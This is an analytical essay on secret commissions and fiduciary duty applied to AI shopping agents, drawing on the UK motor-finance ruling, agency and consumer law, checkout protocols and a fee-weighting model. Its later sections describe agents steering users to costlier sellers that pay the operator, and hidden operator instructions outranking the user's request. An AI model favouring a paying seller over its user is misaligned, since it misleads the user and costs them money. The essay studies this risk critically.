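The Court of Appeal found for all three customers in October 2024. It held that the dealers were fiduciaries, and that even a lesser "disinterested duty" to give impartial advice could support a bribery claim. The decision shocked the industry because these deals were so ordinary. The Treasury tried to intervene in the Supreme Court appeal, but the court refused, saying the Treasury's draft submissions contained nothing of substance on the law.

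On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal on both points. It held that nobody is liable for civil bribery unless the person who took the payment owed a fiduciary duty of loyalty. That duty depends on an undertaking to act for someone else to the exclusion of one's own interests. The undertaking can be implied, and courts judge it objectively, so a person can become a fiduciary without intending to. But being able to influence a decision does not make someone a fiduciary. The court's examples were a wine waiter who recommends a bottle and a search engine that ranks products.

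The court found that the dealers had given no undertaking of loyalty to their customers. Each dealer was selling a car for its own profit, as everyone involved could see. Finding the finance was part of making the sale, and customers did not pay for it as a separate service. The dealers also had no authority to commit customers to a loan, since each customer signed the agreement personally. Customers often knew less than the dealer and trusted it to find a suitable deal, but the court held that vulnerability and trust do not create a fiduciary duty without an undertaking of loyalty.

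The customers' barrister, Robert Weir, argued that dealer and customer were opponents while they settled the price of the car, but were on the same side once they turned to the finance. The court called this unrealistic. If the customer could not get acceptable finance, the dealer might have to cut the price or lose the sale, so its own interest lasted until the whole deal was done.

The dealers' promises did not change the result. Mr Wrench gave evidence that both dealers had offered to get him the best rate or terms, and Mr Johnson's form referred to the product that "best meets your individual requirements". The court held that a dealer does not undertake to act selflessly merely by promising to find the best deal. Breaking such a promise might support a claim for breach of contract or misrepresentation. The court contrasted the dealers with the mortgage brokers in *Wood v Commercial First*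 (2021), who provided a separate service and had told borrowers in writing that they would act on the borrowers' behalf. It also accepted that the answer could be different for a service that only makes sense if the provider puts its own interests aside.

The reasoning is more convincing about the dealer's interest in the sale than about its interest in the commission. Any customer knows that a dealer wants to sell the car, but it is less obvious that the dealer also earns more by choosing one lender over another. Mr Johnson testified that he had thought dealers made their money on the cars.

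### Why Mr Johnson still won

Mr Johnson succeeded under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court rewrite or undo a credit agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. A claim under this section doesn't require a fiduciary duty, and the lender has to prove that the relationship was fair. Failing to disclose a commission does not necessarily make the relationship unfair, but two other facts counted heavily against FirstRand.

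One was the size of the commission, which was about 26% of the amount borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. FirstRand argued that Mr Johnson was already paying the lowest interest rate the dealer could offer, so a smaller commission would not have reduced his instalments. The court accepted that the commission had not been added directly to his bill, but FirstRand had to recover the cost from its borrowers somehow. Mr Johnson didn't have to prove that he would have rejected the deal if he had known.

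The other was a hidden tie. The dealer had agreed to offer every customer to FirstRand first, and could go elsewhere only if FirstRand declined. Its form, however, listed a panel of 22 lenders and suggested that it had picked the most suitable product. The court held that the form created a false impression of choice, which careful reading would not have corrected.

Mr Johnson had not read any of the documents, and the trial judge had criticised him for almost wilfully disregarding them. The Supreme Court was more forgiving because he was commercially unsophisticated and the commission clause was buried among many other terms. The agreement drew his attention to clause 10, which dealt with a different subject, while the commission was in clause 13.6. The court ordered FirstRand to pay him the £1,650.95 commission, with interest from July 2017.

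On 7 October 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these lenders, opened a consultation on an industry-wide redress scheme for borrowers, covering motor-finance agreements between 2007 and 2024. At the time, it expected to make the rules in early 2026, according to RPC's *The boundaries of bribery*.

### Consent in a chat purchase

If an operator is a fiduciary, which is disputed, it needs the user's informed consent to keep a payment from a seller. An agent can sometimes get this consent without disclosing the exact sum, if the principal knows enough to judge how large the conflict of interest is. In *Anangel v Ishikawajima* (1990), shipowners knew that a shipbuilder was paying their architect for each ship. The court found that they had consented even though they did not know the amounts, because the amounts were unexceptional. In an 1873 case, a company director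 told his colleagues that he was taking a commission but not that it was far above the usual rate, and the House of Lords held that this was not enough.

Suppose a shopping agent has found the same item at $425 and $450, and only the more expensive seller will pay the operator a $20 commission. The operator might rely on a line in its terms of service, which the user accepted months earlier, stating that it may receive payments from merchants. That line would almost certainly fail to establish the user's informed consent. Like the clause in *Hurstanger*, it mentions only a possibility, and like clause 13.6, it is somewhere few people will look. The Restatement allows consent in advance for a specified type of transaction, but this line doesn't specify the size of the payments or the sellers who make them.

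A notice beside the offer that "we may earn a commission" is better because the user sees it at the right time, though experiments would have to show whether users take it in. It still omits the amount and the fact that only one of the two sellers pays. It might be enough if every seller paid the same modest fee, since the operator would then gain little by preferring one of them. Here it would at most prompt the user to ask questions, and English courts have held since 1874 that giving the principal reason to inquire is not full disclosure.

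The FCA's rules for credit brokers are more lenient. They require a broker to disclose a commission prominently if it could affect the broker's impartiality or the customer's decision, but the broker must give the amount only if the customer asks. A shopping agent could easily answer that question in the chat, but under the fiduciary test it would have to volunteer any material fact.

Showing the exact sum before payment comes closest to meeting that test. If the screen shows that the seller will pay the operator $20 and the user then confirms the purchase, the operator has good evidence of consent. But the figure alone may not be enough, because the agent also has information about the $425 offer, which would affect almost anyone's decision. An agreement to show one merchant's products first would also be material, as the tie was in Mr Johnson's case. Consent to the operator keeping $20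 does not cover steering the user to a worse offer.

An agent that buys without checking back has no final screen to show the sum on, so its operator would need consent beforehand, in terms specific enough for the user to understand the conflict. For example, a user might agree that the operator can keep up to 3% on household goods if it earns the same rate from every seller the agent considers. The Restatement seems to allow this, unless a statute bars users from waiving the duty. That consent would not cover the $20 in this example, which is more than 4% of the price and comes from only one of the two sellers.

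## Whether companies that run shopping agents already owe these duties

Best execution rules bind firms that trade securities, so they do not cover an operator that sells shoes or hotel rooms through an AI agent. Such an operator would owe its users loyalty today only if it were legally their agent. Lawyers mainly dispute two of the conditions for agency, the user's control over the operator and the operator's consent to act for the user.

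### The argument that the operator is an agent

Someone who asks a shopping agent for running shoes under $100 sets a goal and leaves the search, comparison and perhaps payment to the operator's software. A human personal shopper who accepted the same errand would be an agent under agency law. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents are closer to human agents than earlier digital services were, because users now delegate an outcome instead of a series of clicks. Scholars had proposed since 2015 that online platforms should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. Platforms fitted agency law awkwardly because they serve many users with conflicting interests and, unlike shopping agents, seldom take on a task for any one of them.

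Companies also describe their products in the language of agency. When OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), it wrote that the chatbot "acts as the user's AI agent", "just like a digital personal shopper would". Anthropic states in its consumer terms that its services may take actions on the user's behalf. An operator can consent to act as an agent through its words and conduct, without signing anything. It can also be an agent without charging the user.

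OpenAI's sentence is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the company was describing how ChatGPT passes information between user and merchant, which is a messenger's job. It also stressed that users confirm each step. In the motor-finance case, the UK Supreme Court similarly counted it against the customers that they had each signed the loan personally. OpenAI later scaled the feature back. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, checkout moved to merchants' own websites or their apps within ChatGPT. A chatbot that sends users to a website is only making a referral. The argument for agency is stronger when the software picks an item and pays for it without asking again.

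Under the Restatement, the parties' label for their relationship is not decisive, so a company that runs a shopping agent cannot settle whether it is legally the user's agent by advertising or denying that role.

### The argument that it is not

Agency requires mutual consent, and Desai and Riedl doubt that using software involves it. They expect companies to offer AI agents as a service, under the usual software terms that disclaim perfect operation. The user is then the operator's customer, not its principal.

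American contract law also treats the software as the user's instrument. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means and lets it form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. The user must honour the $450 purchase as if they had clicked the button. The user therefore bears the main burden of agency, responsibility for a deal made by someone else's software, without the main protection, a duty of loyalty.

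Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents, because agency law requires the principal to directly control what the agent does. Cheong and colleagues say that control is spread among the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the providers of its tools. Users cannot see or change most of what these companies do, and have no contract with most of them.

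A user's inability to inspect a shopping agent's reasoning does not by itself show that the user lacks control over it. Clients of human agents cannot inspect their agents' minds either. The Restatement's test is whether the principal can assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. A user can tell a shopping agent to consider only refundable rooms, and can remove the stored card. The system prompt is a harder problem, because a hidden instruction from the operator may outrank the user's request. A court could treat that as proof that the user lacks control, or as disloyalty that the law forbids.

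Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot perform a legal agent's duties. A legal agent must tell the principal what it knows, but a model's explanation of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. A legal agent must also show ordinary professional care, yet no licensing exams, malpractice cases or professional codes establish what a careful AI agent does.

The missing professional standard is a serious obstacle to claims about careless searches, because a court would have little to compare the search with. A claim over a secret commission needs no such standard. Cheong and colleagues warn that blame is hard to assign when several companies shape a model's behaviour, but payment records would show which of them took the merchant's money. English courts also presume that a secret commission influenced the agent who received it.

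None of these scholars concludes that operators already owe their users a fiduciary duty. Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the aims of AI training. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, such as unequal information and unclear authority, but calls for new legal and technical infrastructure to deal with them. Genasci Smith and colleagues regard agency law as a template for the duty, which they think a statute or regulation would have to impose. Cheong and colleagues see a danger in undivided loyalty, since an agent devoted to its user might ignore safety rules. That worry has little force for shopping, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions.

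Their caution seems right for an assistant that only recommends products. It is less convincing for an operator that advertises its assistant as a personal shopper, lets it choose and pay, and takes money from the seller it chose. An American court could find that such an operator is the user's agent under the existing definition of agency. The claim would be harder to make in Britain, where the operator must have undertaken to put its own interests aside.

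### The terms that users accept

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on April 19, 2026. Greenwood distinguishes four postures a company can take.

| Posture | What the company does in its terms | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Express disclaimer | Denies that it is an agent, partner or fiduciary | OpenAI's and xAI's terms for businesses |
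| Implicit risk allocation | Does not deny agency, but makes users bear the risk of relying on the product | Consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Silence or ambiguity | Neither denies agency nor shifts much risk | None |
| Express acceptance | Accepts defined duties, such as loyalty, care or disclosure of conflicts | None |

All four consumer products fell into the same group, whether or not the user paid for a subscription. Greenwood first classed ChatGPT as having an express disclaimer, but later found that the clause denying agency was in OpenAI's business agreement, not its consumer terms. Consumers therefore face one fewer obstacle than business customers in arguing that OpenAI is their agent. Outside the AI industry, Greenwood found an express disclaimer in the user agreement of Consumer Reports, which tests products on shoppers' behalf.

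Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. Users also accept that these actions may contain errors or not work as intended, and that they should check the actions before relying on them. Anthropic excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows, and caps any remaining liability at the greater of $100 or the user's last six months of fees. In Greenwood's survey, xAI's cap was $100 or the amount paid, and Google's was $200 or a year's fees.

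OpenAI has since shifted more of the risk of agents to users. Its main consumer terms took effect on January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, recorded the same text in October in *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026). But on September 30, 2026, OpenAI added responsibilities for people who use its autonomous agents, called Dots, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Users must give a Dot clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what it does, and they are liable for the transactions it makes on their behalf.

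Greenwood overstates the effect of terms like these in thinking that they rule out the most natural basis for a fiduciary duty. Agency law already makes principals responsible for purchases they authorised their agents to make, so a clause to that effect is consistent with agency. The clause determines who must pay the merchant, but not whether the operator may keep the merchant's commission. A broad advance release from fiduciary duties is also unlikely to be enforceable, according to the Restatement's commentary.

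The terms are a greater obstacle to a claim for careless shopping. A user who lost $25 because the agent compared two offers badly would be well under the liability caps, but would first have to overcome the exclusion of damages and the warning to check the agent's work. That warning is hard to reconcile with a product whose main appeal is that it does the work for users.

Software companies can accept the role of agent when customers require it. Greenwood gives the example of software for law firms. Since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), American courts have extended attorney-client privilege to outsiders who act as the lawyer's agent and are needed for the legal advice. Companies that sell software to law firms therefore commonly agree to act as the firms' confidential agents within stated limits. Consumers who click through standard terms have no comparable bargaining power.

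### What courts have decided about travel agents

Travel agents are the closest human precedent, because they choose among suppliers for a customer and often earn commission from them. In *McCollum v. Friendly Hills Travel Center* (1985), a California appeals court held that a travel agent who arranges a holiday, rather than just selling tickets, is the traveller's agent for that transaction. The travel agent must therefore disclose material information it can reasonably obtain, unless the traveller would find it obvious. A New York court had also treated a travel agent as the customer's agent in *Bucholtz v. Sirotkin Travel* (1974), and held the travel agent responsible when reservations made through a wholesaler failed.

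Other courts have found that the travel company was acting for the supplier. *Secret Hotels2 v HMRC* (2014) concerned a company that sold hotel rooms to holidaymakers through a website. The company set the price and kept the difference between that and the hotel's share. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held that it was the hotels' agent, relying on its written contracts with hotels and customers. The dispute was about tax, but it suggests how operators could avoid a duty to users. An operator could agree to sell as the merchants' agent and state this in its terms, though it would then have trouble advertising itself as the user's personal shopper.

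The High Court of Australia likewise treated a chain of travel agencies as the airlines' agent in *ACCC v Flight Centre* (2016). Flight Centre had pressed three airlines to stop undercutting it with cheaper fares on their own websites, whereas an agent loyal to travellers would have told them about those fares. The court held that this pressure was an attempt to fix prices.

None of these decisions required a travel agent to find the lowest fare, so any such duty would have to come from general principles. Under the Restatement, an agent must pass on facts that it knows, or has reason to know, the principal would want. A traveller's agent who has seen the same seat for less must therefore mention it. An agent who has not looked is in breach only if a reasonably careful agent would have looked, or if the traveller asked for the cheapest fare. In the case of the $450 purchase, an operator acting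 as the user's agent would have to disclose the $425 offer its software had found, but would not necessarily have had to look for one.

Regulators have dealt with fares more directly. US Department of Transportation rules require airlines to commit to telling customers that the airline's lowest fare may be available elsewhere, if that is the case. From 1984 to 2004, American rules also governed the computer systems that travel agents used to search for flights, many of which belonged to airlines. The rules barred the systems' owners from using an airline's identity to rank flights on the screen. This ban on one kind of steering applied to a single industry, and the government let it expire.

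### What consumer law requires without a fiduciary duty

Consumer law applies to operators whether or not they are legally anyone's agent. It is much better at punishing false claims than at stopping operators from favouring sellers who pay them.

| Law | Does it ban steering? | Does it require disclosure of payments? | Does it punish false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Section 5 of the FTC Act | Only if the practice is "unfair", which is untested for shopping agents | If silence would mislead | Yes |
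| US: FTC Endorsement Guides | No | Yes, if the payment could affect an endorsement's credibility | Through Section 5 |
| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Not expressly | If the omission is likely to affect a purchase | Yes |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Not expressly | Yes, for paid ranking in search results | Yes |
| EU: Digital Markets Act | Only when the largest platforms favour their own products | Not its main concern | No |

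In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the FTC's AI cases from 2024 concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, rather than conflicts of interest. A closer precedent is the FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a loan comparison website. The FTC alleged that LendEDU advertised its rankings as objective while selling positions in them, and the company settled for $350,000. An operator that promises the best price but favours merchants that pay it would face the same charge.

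If the operator has made no such promise and its silence is not misleading, the FTC would have to prove unfairness. An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can count as substantial if enough people suffer them. A user can easily avoid losing $25 by checking another shop when an agent only recommends an item, but not when the agent buys it without showing the user first. Genasci Smith and colleagues think conflicts of interest in AI agents could support an unfairness claim, though they find it unclear which practices the FTC would challenge.

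The FTC's Endorsement Guides deal with payment more directly. They call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement, such as a commission on the recommended product. Genasci Smith and colleagues say the Guides should apply to AI agents in theory, but question how regulators would enforce them when an agent acts with no consumer involved. The Guides set out how the FTC interprets Section 5 and are not themselves binding. Under them, an operator can disclose its commission and still pick the $450 offer. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

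The British Act bans misleading statements, omissions of material information and breaches of professional diligence that are likely to change a consumer's decision. It also requires sellers to include compulsory charges in advertised prices, which makes it easier for an agent to compare total costs. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose work in 2026 extends to AI agents, can enforce these rules without going to court and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In principle, the diligence rule could cover steering even when the operator discloses it, but someone would first have to decide what diligence requires of a shopping agent.

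The CMA's earlier work on hotel websites suggests it would start with disclosure. In 2019 Booking.com, Expedia and four other sites agreed to tell users when the commission a hotel pays has affected its place in the results, but they did not have to stop ranking hotels that way.

Australia's consumer regulator took one of those six sites, Trivago, to court over a similar practice. Trivago advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rate for a hotel, but its algorithm gave heavy weight to how much booking sites paid for each click. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest available. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers. The case depended on what Trivago had led consumers to believe, so a site that clearly disclosed its paid ranking would have been much harder to pursue.

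The EU has the most specific disclosure rule. Since May 2022, its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required companies that provide search results to clearly disclose advertisements and any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. Marketplaces and comparison sites must also explain the main factors that determine their rankings. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology is used, so a short list in a chat would probably count. The rule applies less clearly when an agent buys one item without showing the user any results.

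The Digital Markets Act comes closer to a ban on steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that it prohibits designated platforms from favouring their own offerings. An operator outside that small group could still favour its own products, and the prohibition was not written to stop platforms from favouring independent merchants that pay them commission.

If a merchant agrees to a higher commission in return for a better position, the EU's ranking rule requires the operator to disclose this as payment for ranking. A flat commission on every sale probably falls outside the rule, as long as the operator does not use it to decide which offers come first.

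## What merchants pay when an AI agent makes the sale

Most consumer law lets an operator accept payments from sellers if it discloses them. The risk to the user depends on what sellers pay for and whether the payment can influence the agent's choice. The technical standards that AI companies share with merchants help answer both questions because they list the messages the companies exchange during a purchase.

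### One purchase through the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 as an open standard for agentic checkout, in which a user completes a purchase through an AI agent. Its *Architecture* page describes four parties: a buyer, an agent (the AI platform), a seller and a payment provider. The $450 purchase would go through the protocol as follows.

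The seller first sends OpenAI a product feed, a file that lists its goods with their prices, stock, pictures and delivery options. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation, only approved partners can send feeds to ChatGPT, and most should send a full one every day. Optional data, such as reviews and "performance signals", improves a product's ranking, so a seller can rank higher without paying OpenAI. A small shop that cannot produce this data may rank below a seller that charges more.

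The agent then chooses a product and a seller. The protocol has no rules for this step. It covers messages between the agent and the seller or payment provider, while the ranking happens inside the operator's systems. A preference for sellers who pay the operator would not appear in the protocol's messages.

Once the user picks the $450 offer, ChatGPT asks the seller's server to open a checkout session, a running record of the basket, address, delivery and total. The seller replies with the price, tax and shipping options, and recalculates the total whenever the user changes something. In one of OpenAI's examples, the cheapest shipping option is the default. The total can include a line labelled "fee", which the buyer pays, so it belongs in the all-in cost. This fee is separate from what the seller pays OpenAI.

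An AI platform can attach a referral credit to a sale. Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP*, a guide from a payments company that connects AI platforms to merchants, includes an optional field, `affiliate_attribution`, where the platform can name an affiliate provider, a publisher and a campaign. Affiliate schemes pay a commission to whoever sent the buyer. Because some merchants credit the first referrer and others the last, the platform can fill in the field when the session opens and again when the buyer pays. The seller receives this information, but the session data returned for the buyer's screen has no matching field.

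When the user clicks to buy, OpenAI obtains a payment token, a single-use code that stands in for the card. The token works only for one seller and one session, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller charges the card through its own payment provider, and the seller's name appears on the card statement. OpenAI does not make the sale, and the seller pays OpenAI separately from this transaction.

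The seller confirms the order and later sends updates about delivery, refunds and disputed charges. These updates show the buyer the order's current status and give the agent's operator the information it needs to bill a commission on completed sales. OpenAI charged such a commission in 2025, and eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that the seller got it back if the buyer returned the product.

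### Google's protocols and the missing field

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) follows much the same steps, and Amazon uses UCP's checkout for its assistant Alexa+. UCP differs in how sellers join. A seller publishes a profile at a standard address on its own website, and any AI platform with its own profile can contact the seller without registering first, though the seller may refuse. This design makes it easier for an agent to reach shops that have no deal with its operator, but it does not require agents to look for them.

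UCP is also stricter about the moment of payment. UCP's *Checkout Capability* lets an agent fill the basket but requires the user to review the details and place the order on a "trusted and deterministic" screen. The exception is an optional extension that uses AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, to supply cryptographic proof that the user authorised the purchase. This proof would help in a dispute over whether the user agreed to pay $450, but it would not show why the agent chose that seller.

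For referrals, UCP has a broader field, `attribution`. The platform can attach campaign names and click identifiers to a basket or checkout, and the seller keeps a read-only copy with the order, according to UCP's *Schema Reference*. The standard's governing council approved the field in May 2026, according to *The UCP Technical Council Just Shipped Attribution into Core* (Fisher, 2026). The proposal gives the example of a buyer who arrived through a paid Google click. Sellers can use the field to see which advertisement led to a sale by an agent and decide what such advertisements are worth.

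Neither protocol has a field for disclosing to the user what the seller pays the operator. The fields for a checkout session cover goods, taxes, delivery, payment and legal links. Companies could adapt a UCP feature that lets a seller mark a warning as a "disclosure". The platform must then show the warning beside the item and may not hide it or let the user dismiss it. The feature is meant for safety warnings, allergens and similar notices, and Amazon gives Alexa+ developers comparable examples, such as age restrictions and subscription terms. But under UCP the seller decides which disclosures apply, whereas a duty to disclose the fee would fall on the operator.

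A standard fee field would give outsiders a record for each order that they could check against the agent's choices. An operator can already tell its own users about a fee without a new field, because it controls the screen they see.

### OpenAI's promise about product results

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, the first product to use its protocol, on September 29, 2025. American ChatGPT users could buy single items from Etsy sellers, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. OpenAI charged merchants "a small fee on completed purchases". It said the fee did not affect users' prices or product results, and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference in those results.

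The same announcement described a second ranking, for merchants selling the same product. ChatGPT considered availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled". Kahn updated *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) the next day to clarify the distinction between the two rankings.

The two statements are consistent because one is about which products appear and the other is about who sells them. But for a user deciding between $425 and $450 for an identical item, only the ranking of sellers matters, and OpenAI gave weight in that ranking to whether a seller had enabled Instant Checkout. Merchants paid the fee on purchases made through Instant Checkout, so the ranking in practice favored sellers who would pay it.

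OpenAI's stated reason was to improve the user's experience. This is plausible because paying inside the chat saves the user from opening an account at another shop, and some people would pay a few dollars more for that. But OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each factor. If enabling checkout counted as much as a $5 price difference, it would rarely have cost users much. If it counted for more than $25, the $450 seller could have come first even if OpenAI ignored the fee.

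### The retreat of March 2026

Few merchants took part in ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Shopify's president said about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*, relaying a report by The Information, described users who researched products in ChatGPT but bought them elsewhere.

When OpenAI moved checkout to merchants' own websites and apps, it said in a blog post that the first version of Instant Checkout had lacked flexibility, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms*. Other reported difficulties included keeping product data accurate, handling multi-item baskets and connecting loyalty schemes.

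Walmart's results suggest that shoppers were also reluctant. According to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*, a Walmart executive said that conversion was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that redirected to Walmart's website. The comparison may exaggerate the checkout's effect, since people who click through to a shop may already be more determined to buy. Gap, by contrast, began selling directly inside Google's Gemini.

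OpenAI had charged its fee on purchases completed through Instant Checkout, so the retreat left it few sales to charge for. Search Engine Land pointed out that advertising could become a more important source of income if sales happened outside ChatGPT. Sellers would then pay earlier, for users' attention rather than for a completed sale, and those payments would be harder to connect to any one purchase.

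### Who charges what at the end of 2026

OpenAI returned to payments in November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wallet that lets OpenAI's agents buy things with the user's approval and without seeing the card details. At first it is available only through Dots, to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Sellers can accept it with their existing systems if they do not block agents. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) cites CNBC's report that OpenAI is taking no cut of these transactions to start. This arrangement is better for users than Instant Checkout was, because the agent can pay sellers who have no agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI earns nothing from any of them. CNBC also reported that the purchases could eventually become a source of revenue.

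The other large companies mostly take sellers' money through advertising or through marketplaces they already run. The table draws partly on a list of advertising networks for AI agents that Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues compiled in November (*Ads for Agents*, 2026).

| Company | How sellers' money comes in | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT, but no cut of Wallet purchases at launch | 2026 |
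| Google | Advertising, which subsidises free product listings | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Advertising in Copilot | 2026 |
| Amazon | Marketplace commissions and sponsored products | 2026 |
| Perplexity | Has sold advertising, and reserved its buying feature for paying subscribers | 2025–2026 |
| Hotel booking and comparison sites | Commission on bookings, or a payment for each click | 2019–2022 |

The entries for Google's listings and Perplexity's buying feature come from Forrester. Its *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* compared them with OpenAI's fee when Instant Checkout launched. The evidence on travel comes from the British and Australian cases about hotel websites.

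Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT's advertisements, which found them below the answer and separate from the generated text, where a user can ignore them much as on a search page. An agent that buys without showing a page has nowhere to put an advertisement, so a seller who wanted to reach that agent's user would have to influence what the agent buys.

Percentages are scarce. eWeek described even OpenAI's 2025 fee as undisclosed, so the 10% rate in the calculations below is an assumption.

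### Advertisements served through tool servers

Sellers can also pay companies other than the agent's operator to put results in front of the agent. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling outside tools, which may run on servers that someone else owns. If a shopping tool returns a paid result, the agent reads it along with the unpaid ones, and the user sees a label marking it as paid only if the agent passes the label on.

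Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded openly and listed their tools. They then sent harmless queries to tools that only read data and checked the answers for paid links. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the responding servers (0.57%), and 226 returned advertisements during the tests. Advertising was even rarer in software packages that users install on their own machines, appearing in 52 of 122,656.

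Where advertisements did appear, disclosure was poor. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Almost two-thirds of the links concealed their destination. When the researchers narrowed a question or rephrased it to show an intention to buy, the tools returned a substantially different set of advertisements, but the disclosure stayed the same.

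The percentages count servers, but one popular shopping tool could affect more purchases than hundreds of rarely used ones. The census could not test almost 160,000 servers that require a login, so it gives a lower limit on the amount of advertising. Even so, advertising was rare on public servers in November 2026. The researchers expect it to grow because 173 networks sell or have sold advertising aimed at agents or chat apps.

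Most of the advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues could attribute were affiliate links inserted by the server's owner, with no advertising network involved. An affiliate link does not prove that a result is biased, because the owner may have ranked the products honestly and then added commission codes to the links. But a rule that covered only the big advertising networks would miss these owners. The researchers therefore propose that MCP results carry a standard note on each paid item, giving the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for the selection and the link's destination. The user's software could display this note regardless of what the model wrote in its answer.

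### When a fee changes the choice

A simple formula shows how large a payment must be to change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gives each offer a score:

score = −price + *w* × fee

Here *w* is the weight the agent gives to the operator's revenue. If *w* is 0, the agent chooses on price alone. If *w* is 1, a dollar for the operator counts as much as a dollar saved by the user.

Suppose two sellers offer the same item, one at $425 and one at $450, and only the more expensive seller pays the agent's operator a 10% fee, which comes to $45. If *w* is the weight the agent gives the operator's money relative to the user's, the $425 offer scores −425 and the $450 offer scores −450 + 45*w*. The $450 offer wins if 45*w* is more than 25, or *w* is above about 0.56. An agent could therefore value the user's money almost twice as highly as the operator's and still choose the more expensive offer.

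Now suppose both sellers pay 10%. The cheaper one pays $42.50, so the operator gains only $2.50 by choosing the other, while the user loses $25. The $450 offer wins only if *w* is above 10. Few companies would deliberately value their own dollar at ten of their customer's, so a uniform fee removes most of the bias between these two sellers.

It does not remove the bias against sellers who pay no fee. If a third shop sells the item for $400 and pays no fee, the $425 partner merchant still beats it once *w* is above about 0.59. The table gives the value *w* must exceed in each situation at three rates.

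| Fee rate | $450 beats $425, and only the $450 seller pays | $450 beats $425, and both pay | $425 beats $400, and only the $425 seller pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.85 | 33.3 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 5 | 0.29 |

If every partner instead paid a flat $20 an order, the agent would never prefer the $450 partner to the $425 one, whatever the value of *w*, because both would pay the same fee. But it would still choose the $425 partner over the non-paying shop at $400 if *w* exceeded 1.25.

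Refunding the fee on returned goods weakens the incentive a little. If buyers returned a fifth of such orders, the expected fee on the $450 sale would fall from $45 to $36, and the threshold would rise from 0.56 to 0.69. The refund does little for a buyer who overpaid for a perfectly good item, since a buyer who never sees the cheaper offer has no reason to return it.

A fee on completed sales also gives the agent a reason to recommend a purchase when the user would be better off buying nothing. Suppose the $450 item is worth only $420 to the user. Buying it leaves the user $30 worse off, but with *w* at 1 the operator's $45 fee outweighs that loss. Uniform fees do not remove this incentive, because the alternative is no sale and no fee. Percentage fees also favor more expensive products, since the operator earns $30 more on a $900 laptop than on a $600 one.

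A formula like this can describe what an agent does even if its operator never wrote one down. A company that adjusts its agent to increase revenue, or just completed sales, may give the fee some weight without anybody choosing a value for *w*. Outsiders would have to infer *w* from the agent's choices.

### Which payments the secret-commission rule would cover

If the operator owes its user a duty of loyalty, the Restatement's ban on material benefits from third parties covers more than what people usually call commissions. The classifications below apply the ban to payments that no court has yet considered.

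| Payment | Within the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on a completed sale | Yes | The seller pays because of the user's purchase |
| Affiliate commission to the operator | Yes | It also depends on the purchase, even if a network passes on the money |
| Payment for a higher ranking | Yes | The seller is buying influence over the agent's choice |
| Separate advertisement beside the answer | Probably | The operator sells access to its own principal |
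| Affiliate commission kept by a tool server's owner | Probably not | The owner has usually not undertaken to act for the user |
| Better product data from a seller | No | It is information for the search, not a payment |
| User's subscription | No | The money comes from the principal |

Informed consent would lift the ban, but OpenAI's 2025 announcement mentioned the merchant fee without giving the amount. That makes the fee much like the half-secret commission in *Hurstanger*. A user who read the announcement would still not have known how strong the incentive was.

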